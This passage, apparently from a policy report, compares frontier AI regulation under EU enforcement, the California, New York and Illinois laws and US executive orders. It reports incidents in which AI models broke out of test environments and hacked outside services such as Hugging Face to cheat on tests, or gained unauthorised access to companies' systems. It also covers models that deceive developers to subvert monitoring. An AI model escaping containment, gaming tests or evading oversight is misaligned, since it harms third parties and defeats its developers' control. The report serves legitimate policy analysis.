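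3. Under Article 93, it can require a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases it can require the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.
4. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The 3% limit becomes the higher one once a company's turnover passes €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, it would exceed €9 billion. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for ignoring a request for information or refusing access to a model. However, Article 101, as the EU enacted it in 2024, applies the 3% limit to both.

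The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that the Office calls "technical compliance dialogues" its preferred first tool and turns to formal powers if these fail. A provider can also offer commitments to address a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them legally binding and accept them instead of taking further action. EU competition authorities settle many cases this way, and the results depend heavily on how specific the commitments are.

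Older models still have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The experts who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models it concerned. All three were released early enough to qualify for the later deadline, but the current leading models were not.

### What the AI Omnibus changed

In July 2026, the EU adopted the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act. It mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for systems that form part of regulated products.

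The Omnibus did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models or the date when the Commission could start enforcing them. A company that develops a frontier model must therefore already comply with Chapter V, while a company that builds a recruitment tool on that model has another year to meet the high-risk requirements.

The package also expanded the AI Office's responsibilities. Before it was adopted, Christoph explained that it would give the Office sole supervision of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and of systems within very large online platforms. The European Commission describes the same division of work for the rules on transparency and prohibited practices that it began enforcing in August. The Office can thus supervise both ChatGPT and the GPT model inside it, rather than leaving the chatbot to a national authority.

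The Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content about people without their consent. These bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

### The enforcement record so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, Mätzler reports. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, discussed them in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. It separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright, after many developers had published little or nothing about their training data. Virkkunen did not name the recipients.

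By then, several incidents during safety tests had made the questions more urgent. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that they did so to cheat on the test. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, and in September Google disclosed that one of its Gemini models had entered the systems of three companies.

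In an earlier case, in May, OpenAI's models escaped from testing and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file the report the Act required on this incident, according to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

The Commission's public statements became sharper. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that on 11 September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was high time for providers to "get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises October press reports that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's incidents because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

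In November the Commission sent the companies further questions, listed in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that the newest models are harder to monitor.

The AI Office may soon open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the office was preparing the cases. They could open in December, though Faisal (2026) notes in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* that the decision may slip into January. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

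Four months without a formal case is not especially slow by the Commission's standards. Christoph recalls that after the Digital Services Act's duties for very large online platforms took effect in August 2023, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months but fined nobody in the first year.

The companies could point out that OpenAI's incidents in May and July happened before the Commission had its enforcement powers, and during the grace period it had promised signatories. The Commission would probably have a stronger case if it found that a company had given a misleading answer to a formal request or had continued unsafe practices after August.

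### Whether the powers reach models still in testing

The incidents also raise the legal question of whether the systemic-risk duties apply during testing, which is when the models escaped. The Commission repeated to Soares its view that the duties cover a model's whole lifecycle. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agrees that the legal powers exist.

Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel is less sure. He points out that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a company places something on the market, and says there is no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply before then.

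Even if the Commission is right about the duties, its strongest remedies are poorly suited to these cases. It cannot recall a model that nobody outside the company has received. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin adds that a provider can simply say it has shut the model down and moved on to another. He suggests that regulators clarify which safeguards they could require, such as limiting a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the problem. Such limits seem more useful than a recall because they would address the dangerous part of the test.

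OpenAI and Anthropic are also in a weaker position than a company that never signed the Code. By signing it, they agreed to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They could still dispute whether the Act itself applies to an unreleased model, but they could hardly claim to have thought their commitments didn't cover safety during testing.

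### Whether the AI Office has enough staff

The unit responsible for using the new powers had 36 people when those powers took effect, according to Stan. Outside experts have recommended far more staff. In July 2025, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Safety and Security chapter called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 to implement the Act as a whole. Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

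Nair (2026) reports that the Office was recruiting about 40 more contract staff, including technologists, lawyers and operations staff, with applications due by 8 September 2026. If all of them joined the 36-person unit, it would have about 76 people, still less than half of Pour Demain's figure. The Office can also draw on the scientific panel, and it has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which may bring it information that its own staff would not find.

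Whom the Office can hire may matter more than how many people it has. The chapter compares it unfavourably with the UK's AI Security Institute, which has no regulation to enforce but has recruited experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching them directly, paying well above usual government salaries and hiring quickly. The Office needs such experts because much of the information it receives is the developers' own account of their models. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, Pour Demain and other groups urge the EU to build the capacity to check these accounts, for example on how much compute a company used and how its models scored in tests.

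The workload will also depend on how many models the Office must supervise. The drafters wrote the chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the systemic-risk duties. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, make it easier for providers to contest their classification, or consider criteria based on capability.

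## What do the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois require?

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law for developers of frontier models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, came first, and the other two states copied most of its wording. All three laws require the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents to the state. Developers do not need a regulator's approval to train or release a model.

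Only California's law is in force so far. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's law and most of Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027.

### Which models and developers the laws cover

The California statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The definition sets no standard of performance, whereas the EU's requires a general-purpose model to perform its tasks competently. The law doesn't use the term "AGI", although legislators discussed it while considering the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the bill's September 2025 hearing, described a race to create AGI and raised the possibility that people could ask a sufficiently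 advanced AGI to build its own successor.

The threshold of 10^26 operations for a frontier model applies to the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards) or other material modification. In the earlier example, a model's main training run took 6 × 10^25 operations. If its developer then uses another 5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total comes to 1.1 × 10^26 and the model crosses the threshold.

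A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a model for which it intends to use that much computation, so it can owe duties before training ends. A company that only adapts someone else's frontier model probably does not qualify, because the definition refers to the computation the company itself has used or intends to use. A small firm could therefore download an open frontier model, remove its safeguards and release the result without owing any duties under the Act.

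The heavier duties apply to *large frontier developers*, which are frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The revenue can come from any business, so a frontier lab owned by a big retailer would qualify even if the lab itself sold nothing. Money from investors isn't revenue, so an independent lab with no product would not qualify, even if it had raised billions and was openly trying to build AGI.

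New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds and almost the same definitions.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of the duties concern *catastrophic risk*, which all three states define in nearly identical words. The term covers foreseeable and material risks that a company, by building, storing, using or releasing a frontier model, will contribute in a material way to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing over $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of the following:

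- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risk from information that people can find in substantially similar form somewhere other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

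Because the definition requires a single incident, it leaves out harm that builds up gradually, such as the manipulation of a large population. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must assess the risk of such manipulation. The definition covers a model that helps a terrorist make a weapon, even though a human is in charge, but it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human supervision. A billion-dollar attack in which a hacker closely directed the model would therefore seem to fall outside the definition.

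### The framework and the reports on each model

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must write and publish a frontier AI framework that describes its approach to ten topics. Among other things, the framework must explain:

- how the developer decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and what safeguards it then applies;
- how it reviews those safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively within the company;
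- how it uses outside parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- how it protects the parameters of unreleased models from theft or tampering;
- how it responds to critical safety incidents;
- how it manages risks from its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The Act sets no standards for these topics. A developer decides what level of capability is dangerous and which safeguards are enough. However, it must "implement" and "comply with" whatever framework it publishes, and the state can seek a penalty if it does not. This makes voluntary safety policies enforceable, though a cautious lawyer might advise the company to promise less. The developer must review the framework every year and can weaken it at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

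The second main document is a *transparency report*, which every frontier developer must publish by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic version covers only matters such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They can include this information in the *system card* that many of them already publish with a new model.

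A developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to a third party, and giving the model to an outside evaluator does not count. A company could therefore build an extremely capable model and use it for years to do AI research without ever having to publish a report on it.

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The Assembly committee's analysis calls this particularly important because the most serious risks may emerge well before release. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests, so outside researchers cannot check them.

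The Act also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

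### Incidents that developers must report

All frontier developers, including those below the revenue line, must report a *critical safety incident* to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The Act lists four kinds of incident:

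- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, changes them or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to elicit it does not count.

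An incident that has harmed nobody is reportable only if it involves deception. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, nobody is known to have been physically injured. Under California's definition, OpenAI would probably have had to report this only if the models had deceived the company and shown a materially greater catastrophic risk. The EU's Code covers many more near misses because it calls for a report on any serious cybersecurity breach that a model causes.

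### Whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not stop them from telling the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable colleague about a violation of the Act, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It also may not punish them for doing so. Unlike the reporting duties, these protections also cover dangers from a frontier developer's smaller foundation models.

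Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such concerns and tell the employee each month how they are addressing the concern. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees.

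California's civil penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with the EU's limit of 3%. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to publish its transparency report breaks the law but faces no fine under the Act. New York and Illinois also limit their main penalties to large developers.

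### What New York changes

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators that they would revise it, and she signed the revision on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The revision, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the original text and replaced it with a rather different one based on California's law.

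Developers in New York will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it cannot delay the deadline by leaving its investigation open. New York's 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.

A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates New York's banks and insurers, will administer the law. The department can issue any rules it needs to implement the Act, while California's Office of Emergency Services can make rules only on narrow points, such as which federal standards are equivalent to the state's. This broader rulemaking power may be New York's most important change. A developer's framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each of the ten topics,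 and the department could presumably specify by rule how much detail is enough. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade and may want a similar role in AI.

The office will also have to agree before a developer can send reports on internal use less often than every three months. In California, the developer only has to inform the state of its schedule.

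Large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless they have filed a disclosure statement with the office and paid their share of its costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The company must renew it at least every two years. This is closer to registration than to a licence, since the company does not have to show that its models are safe. The office can charge $1,000 for each day that a company fails to file or to correct false information.

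The maximum penalty for breaching the main duties is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The revised Act contains no whistleblower protections.

### What Illinois adds

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini, most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits start a year later. The delay to the framework matters little in practice, because any company that must publish one in Illinois almost certainly has to publish one in California already.

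Illinois is the only one of the three states to require outside audits. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out how the audit works:

1. The developer chooses an auditor with demonstrated competence, including experience of working with experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
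2. The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. For security, the developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises or take no notes.
3. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. Those controls include whether the senior staff in charge of compliance have real authority.
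4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state.

The auditor checks whether a developer has met the law's requirements on frameworks and reports, but does not have to judge whether the developer's models are safe. A company with a weak framework could pass by following it. Still, an auditor who can read the unredacted documents should be able to tell whether the company runs the tests it describes, which the public cannot tell from its website.

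Suitable auditors may be hard to find. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that traditional auditors may know too little about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence.

Most of Illinois's other duties resemble those in California and New York. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General within 72 hours. The maximum penalties are the same as New York's. The whistleblower rules closely follow California's SB 53, which already requires an anonymous reporting channel and monthly updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents both as improvements on California's rules.

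| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 |
| Responsible body | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Reports if danger is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
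| Disclosure statement | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower rules in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum main penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three states also let developers follow an equivalent federal standard if one appears. In California and New York, the federal standard can replace only the state's rules on reporting incidents. In Illinois, it can replace the whole Act, but only if it requires audits at least as strict as the state's. Federal officials may instead try to override the state laws altogether.

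### What California dropped on the way from SB 1047

California's legislators had tried to require audits before. In 2024 they passed SB 1047, a much stricter bill by Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the bill would have required developers to take safety measures before training, including building a way to shut the whole system down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

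A new state board would have overseen the bill's rules, and operators of large computing clusters would have had to check whether customers intended to train a covered model. The penalty for a model that caused certain kinds of harm could have reached 10% of the cost of the computation used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

Newsom vetoed the bill. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions. He then asked experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to recommend a new approach. Their June 2025 report emphasised transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation.

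SB 53 followed much of this advice, but legislators weakened it further before they passed it:

- They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
- They raised the revenue line from $100 million to $500 million.
- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- They took away the Attorney General's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers.
- They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so outside testers and auditors do not have them.
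- They made risk assessments of internal use confidential.

New York's bill also lost its strictest parts. According to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025), the version legislators first passed would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In each state, a bill that would have forbidden some releases became a law that requires companies to explain their decisions.

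### Arguments for and against the laws

Anthropic supported SB 53, telling legislators that the bill would formalise practices it and other leading developers already followed. It argued that without a law, companies might cut back on safety and disclosure to keep up with rivals. This seems to be the best argument for such a modest law. Voluntary commitments are easiest to abandon when competition is fiercest, and SB 53 at least makes a developer announce and justify the change. But if the law mostly requires what the leading companies already did, it probably adds little to their safety in the short term.

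Supporters also hoped that the states would fill a gap left by Congress. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York and Illinois have since used it as one. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the result a de facto national standard, because frontier developers will operate in these states as well as the rest of the country. That is plausible for published documents, since anyone can read a framework on a company's website, but less so for reports to one state's emergency office, which are not available to everyone.

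The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it. They mainly argued that the law should focus on the risk a model poses rather than the size of its developer. They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built influential models despite being much smaller than its American competitors. Newsom's experts had likewise cautioned against thresholds based on general features of a company, such as its revenue.

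The objection has some force, although SB 53 still requires a frontier developer with little revenue to report incidents and publish a basic transparency report. Such a developer doesn't have to publish a framework or summarise its risk assessments, the duties that deal most directly with catastrophic risk. One remedy would be to apply these duties to every frontier developer. Few companies can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations, so the extra paperwork would probably not burden many true start-ups.

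The trade groups also objected that a company could face a $1 million penalty for a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. SB 53 ties the penalty to the severity of the violation but does not include a correction period. The groups also worried that the state's files on internal use could attract hackers and foreign governments. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to restrict access to these files, though their safety will still depend on the office's own security.

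### California's yearly review of its definitions

California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risks and that the state might then need further legislation. They therefore required the California Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year, and to make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027.

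The department must consider the thresholds in federal law and international standards, and consult academics, companies and open-source developers. It must also consider whether a company could tell before training that the law would cover it, and whether outsiders could verify this. Under the present thresholds, a company can predict fairly well whether it will be covered, because it can estimate its compute and knows its revenue. Outsiders have more difficulty verifying this, because developers do not have to publish how much compute they used.

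The Assembly committee's analysis notes that more efficient training may reduce the compute needed to build a dangerous model, and that the department may recommend criteria based on what models can do. Such criteria could cover a small but very capable model that the current law does not, though a developer might not know whether a model was covered until after training and testing it. The legislature would have to pass a new law to adopt the department's recommendations.

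## What has the US federal government put in force?

Congress has passed no law that sets safety duties for developers of advanced AI. The federal government has relied on executive orders, agreements with companies to test their models, and a few provisions about its own use of AI. Most of the AI legislation that Congress has passed is in its yearly defence acts, according to Lawfare, a legal publication. Older laws, such as those on consumer protection, still apply to AI companies, and several pending bills would create new duties.

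### The reporting rules that Trump revoked

Developers briefly had a federal duty to report on their largest models. President Joe Biden created it in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets presidents demand information from industry. Companies had to report to the Commerce Department if they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. They had to describe how they protected the model's parameters and share the results of safety tests, but they did not need permission to release the model. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes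 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful". The state frontier laws still use the 10^26 figure.

### What Executive Order 14409 does

Trump returned to the subject after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. He was due to sign an order on 21 May but cancelled the event, telling reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to Fortune (2026). In the milder version he signed on 2 June, he asked for up to 30 days' early access to advanced models, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

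The text of Executive Order 14409, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the administration's reasons. It credits America's lead in AI partly to a refusal to burden the industry with regulation, but accepts that advanced AI raises new national security concerns that agencies need to address together. Its answer is to work with companies voluntarily. Section 3 sets out how:

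1. Several agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model counts as a *covered frontier model*.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, makes the determination after consulting other officials.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered.
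4. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can, for example, strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

In the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, so the government might see the model well over a month before the public does. News reports often describe the 30 days as a period before public release.

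The order identifies advanced AI by its tested capability, with no threshold for compute or revenue. It considers only cyber capability, so a model that could give expert help with a biological weapon would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. A developer cannot tell from public information whether its model is covered. The order does not mention AGI, but a system that could learn any task would presumably learn to hack and so be covered.

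The final clause of section 3 provides that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. This clause limits only what officials can do under section 3, and section 5 expressly preserves any powers they have under other laws. Section 5 also prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court, so a developer could not use it to sue the government for keeping a model longer than 30 days.

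Much of the rest of the order concerns defence against hackers. It sets up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can coordinate the search for software flaws, and directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to AI security tools. It also directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

### The framework that the White House has not published

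Agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Staff went over it the next day with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Reports differ on whether the leading labs had already seen it. Constantin (2026) writes in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, while people familiar with the plans told Semafor that the labs had not yet seen the details.

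Three sources told Axios that the administration does not plan to publish the framework and will give details only to participating companies (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Constantin notes that the benchmark and thresholds are classified but the framework is not, so classification alone can't explain the decision not to publish it.

Most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from people briefed on the August meetings, whose accounts appear in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026):

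- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition.
- It excludes open models, and nothing in it restricts them after release.
- During the review, the government keeps the model in a high-security environment and logs who uses it.
- Officials from several agencies take part in the review.

At the meetings, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models when they are close to release. If companies follow that advice, reviewers will learn little about models that developers use internally for months before release.

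Excluding open models leaves a significant gap. A developer cannot take back an open model once people have downloaded it, so testing before release is more valuable for open models than for closed ones. The administration may have reasoned that the leading open models are Chinese and their developers would not volunteer anyway. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy also says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was never the right tool for models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen. But the exclusion also applies to open models from American companies, which might well cooperate.

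Fortune reported that the companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement, but people across the political spectrum have objected to its secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). In September, more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Two Democratic senators then asked how far industry had influenced it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner asked, among other things, whether it would stop companies from sharing models with foreign governments (2026,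 *The Many Open Questions*).

The administration has meanwhile continued to prefer cooperation. On 29 September it issued another executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), together with an industry accord. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

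### Who checks the NSA's decisions

Mingyan Liu makes two more specific criticisms of Executive Order 14409 in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. She argues that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the process can catch errors. She also objects that the order has no public criteria for trusted partners, who get access to some of the most powerful models before anyone else.

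Liu would keep the benchmark classified but bring in outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres have secure facilities and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would publish criteria for trusted partners. The government would still make the final decisions.

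This seems a sensible way to get a second opinion without revealing the benchmark. However, the centres already work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the AI companies than of the NSA, whose judgement they would be checking.

### Whether the scheme is voluntary in practice

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic took both models off the market. Forlini recounts that the company then worked with the government on their security before making them available again.

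Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch but limited it at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI went ahead the next day.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these events turned a voluntary scheme into a licensing system in practice. The Center, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its main concern is that the president can influence which models reach the public, even though Congress has not explicitly authorised this, there are no published standards and there is no clear way to challenge decisions in court. An administration could secretly favour a company in which the president's family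 had invested, or give one political party early access to a model before an election.

The argument is persuasive about the pressure on companies. OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's products off the market, and refusing would have been a considerable risk. But a developer can still ignore the framework without breaking any rule, which it could not do under a true licensing law. The result is arguably worse than licensing in one respect, since a licensing law would normally set out the standard applicants had to meet and let them appeal.

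### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is the federal body that specialises in testing advanced models. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute. Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it in June 2025 and gave it a stronger focus on national security and American competitiveness.

CAISI oversees an interagency group called TRAINS that tests models for demonstrable risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Leading American developers have agreed to submit models before release, but the government hasn't disclosed the details of these agreements. CAISI cannot fine developers, block releases or compel developers to hand over models.

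Executive Order 14409 does not mention CAISI. The agencies designing the scheme must consult the commerce secretary, through NIST's director, but the NSA decides which models are covered. CAISI's tests cover more kinds of danger than the NSA's benchmark, so CAISI's chemists or biologists could consider a model dangerous even if it is not a covered frontier model.

### The order against state AI laws

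The administration has also tried to limit what the states do. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). One of its complaints is that companies face a "patchwork" of different state rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains. The order uses three methods to reduce them:

- **Lawsuits.** The Attorney General must set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states over AI laws that the administration considers unlawful.
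- **Funding.** Agencies are to attach conditions on state AI laws to some federal grants. Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2025) points out that Congress had considered similar conditions earlier that year and not enacted them.
- **Legislation.** White House advisers must propose a federal law to preempt state ones. Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that the final order limits this proposal in ways that an earlier draft did not, after opposition that included Republicans in Congress. The proposal is not to override state laws on child safety, for example.

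The order cannot cancel a state law by itself. A court would have to find that the law conflicts with the Constitution or with valid federal law, and Congress has passed no frontier AI statute that SB 53 could conflict with. The task force could argue that California is regulating commerce beyond its borders, but in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected that kind of challenge to California's rules on how farmers raise pigs whose meat is sold in the state.

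The Justice Department created the task force in January 2026. So far the threat of lawsuits has not stopped the spread of frontier AI laws. California's SB 53 took effect three weeks after Trump signed the order and is still in force, and New York and Illinois have since followed California. The threat to funding may deter poorer states more than these three.

### A defence law that names AGI

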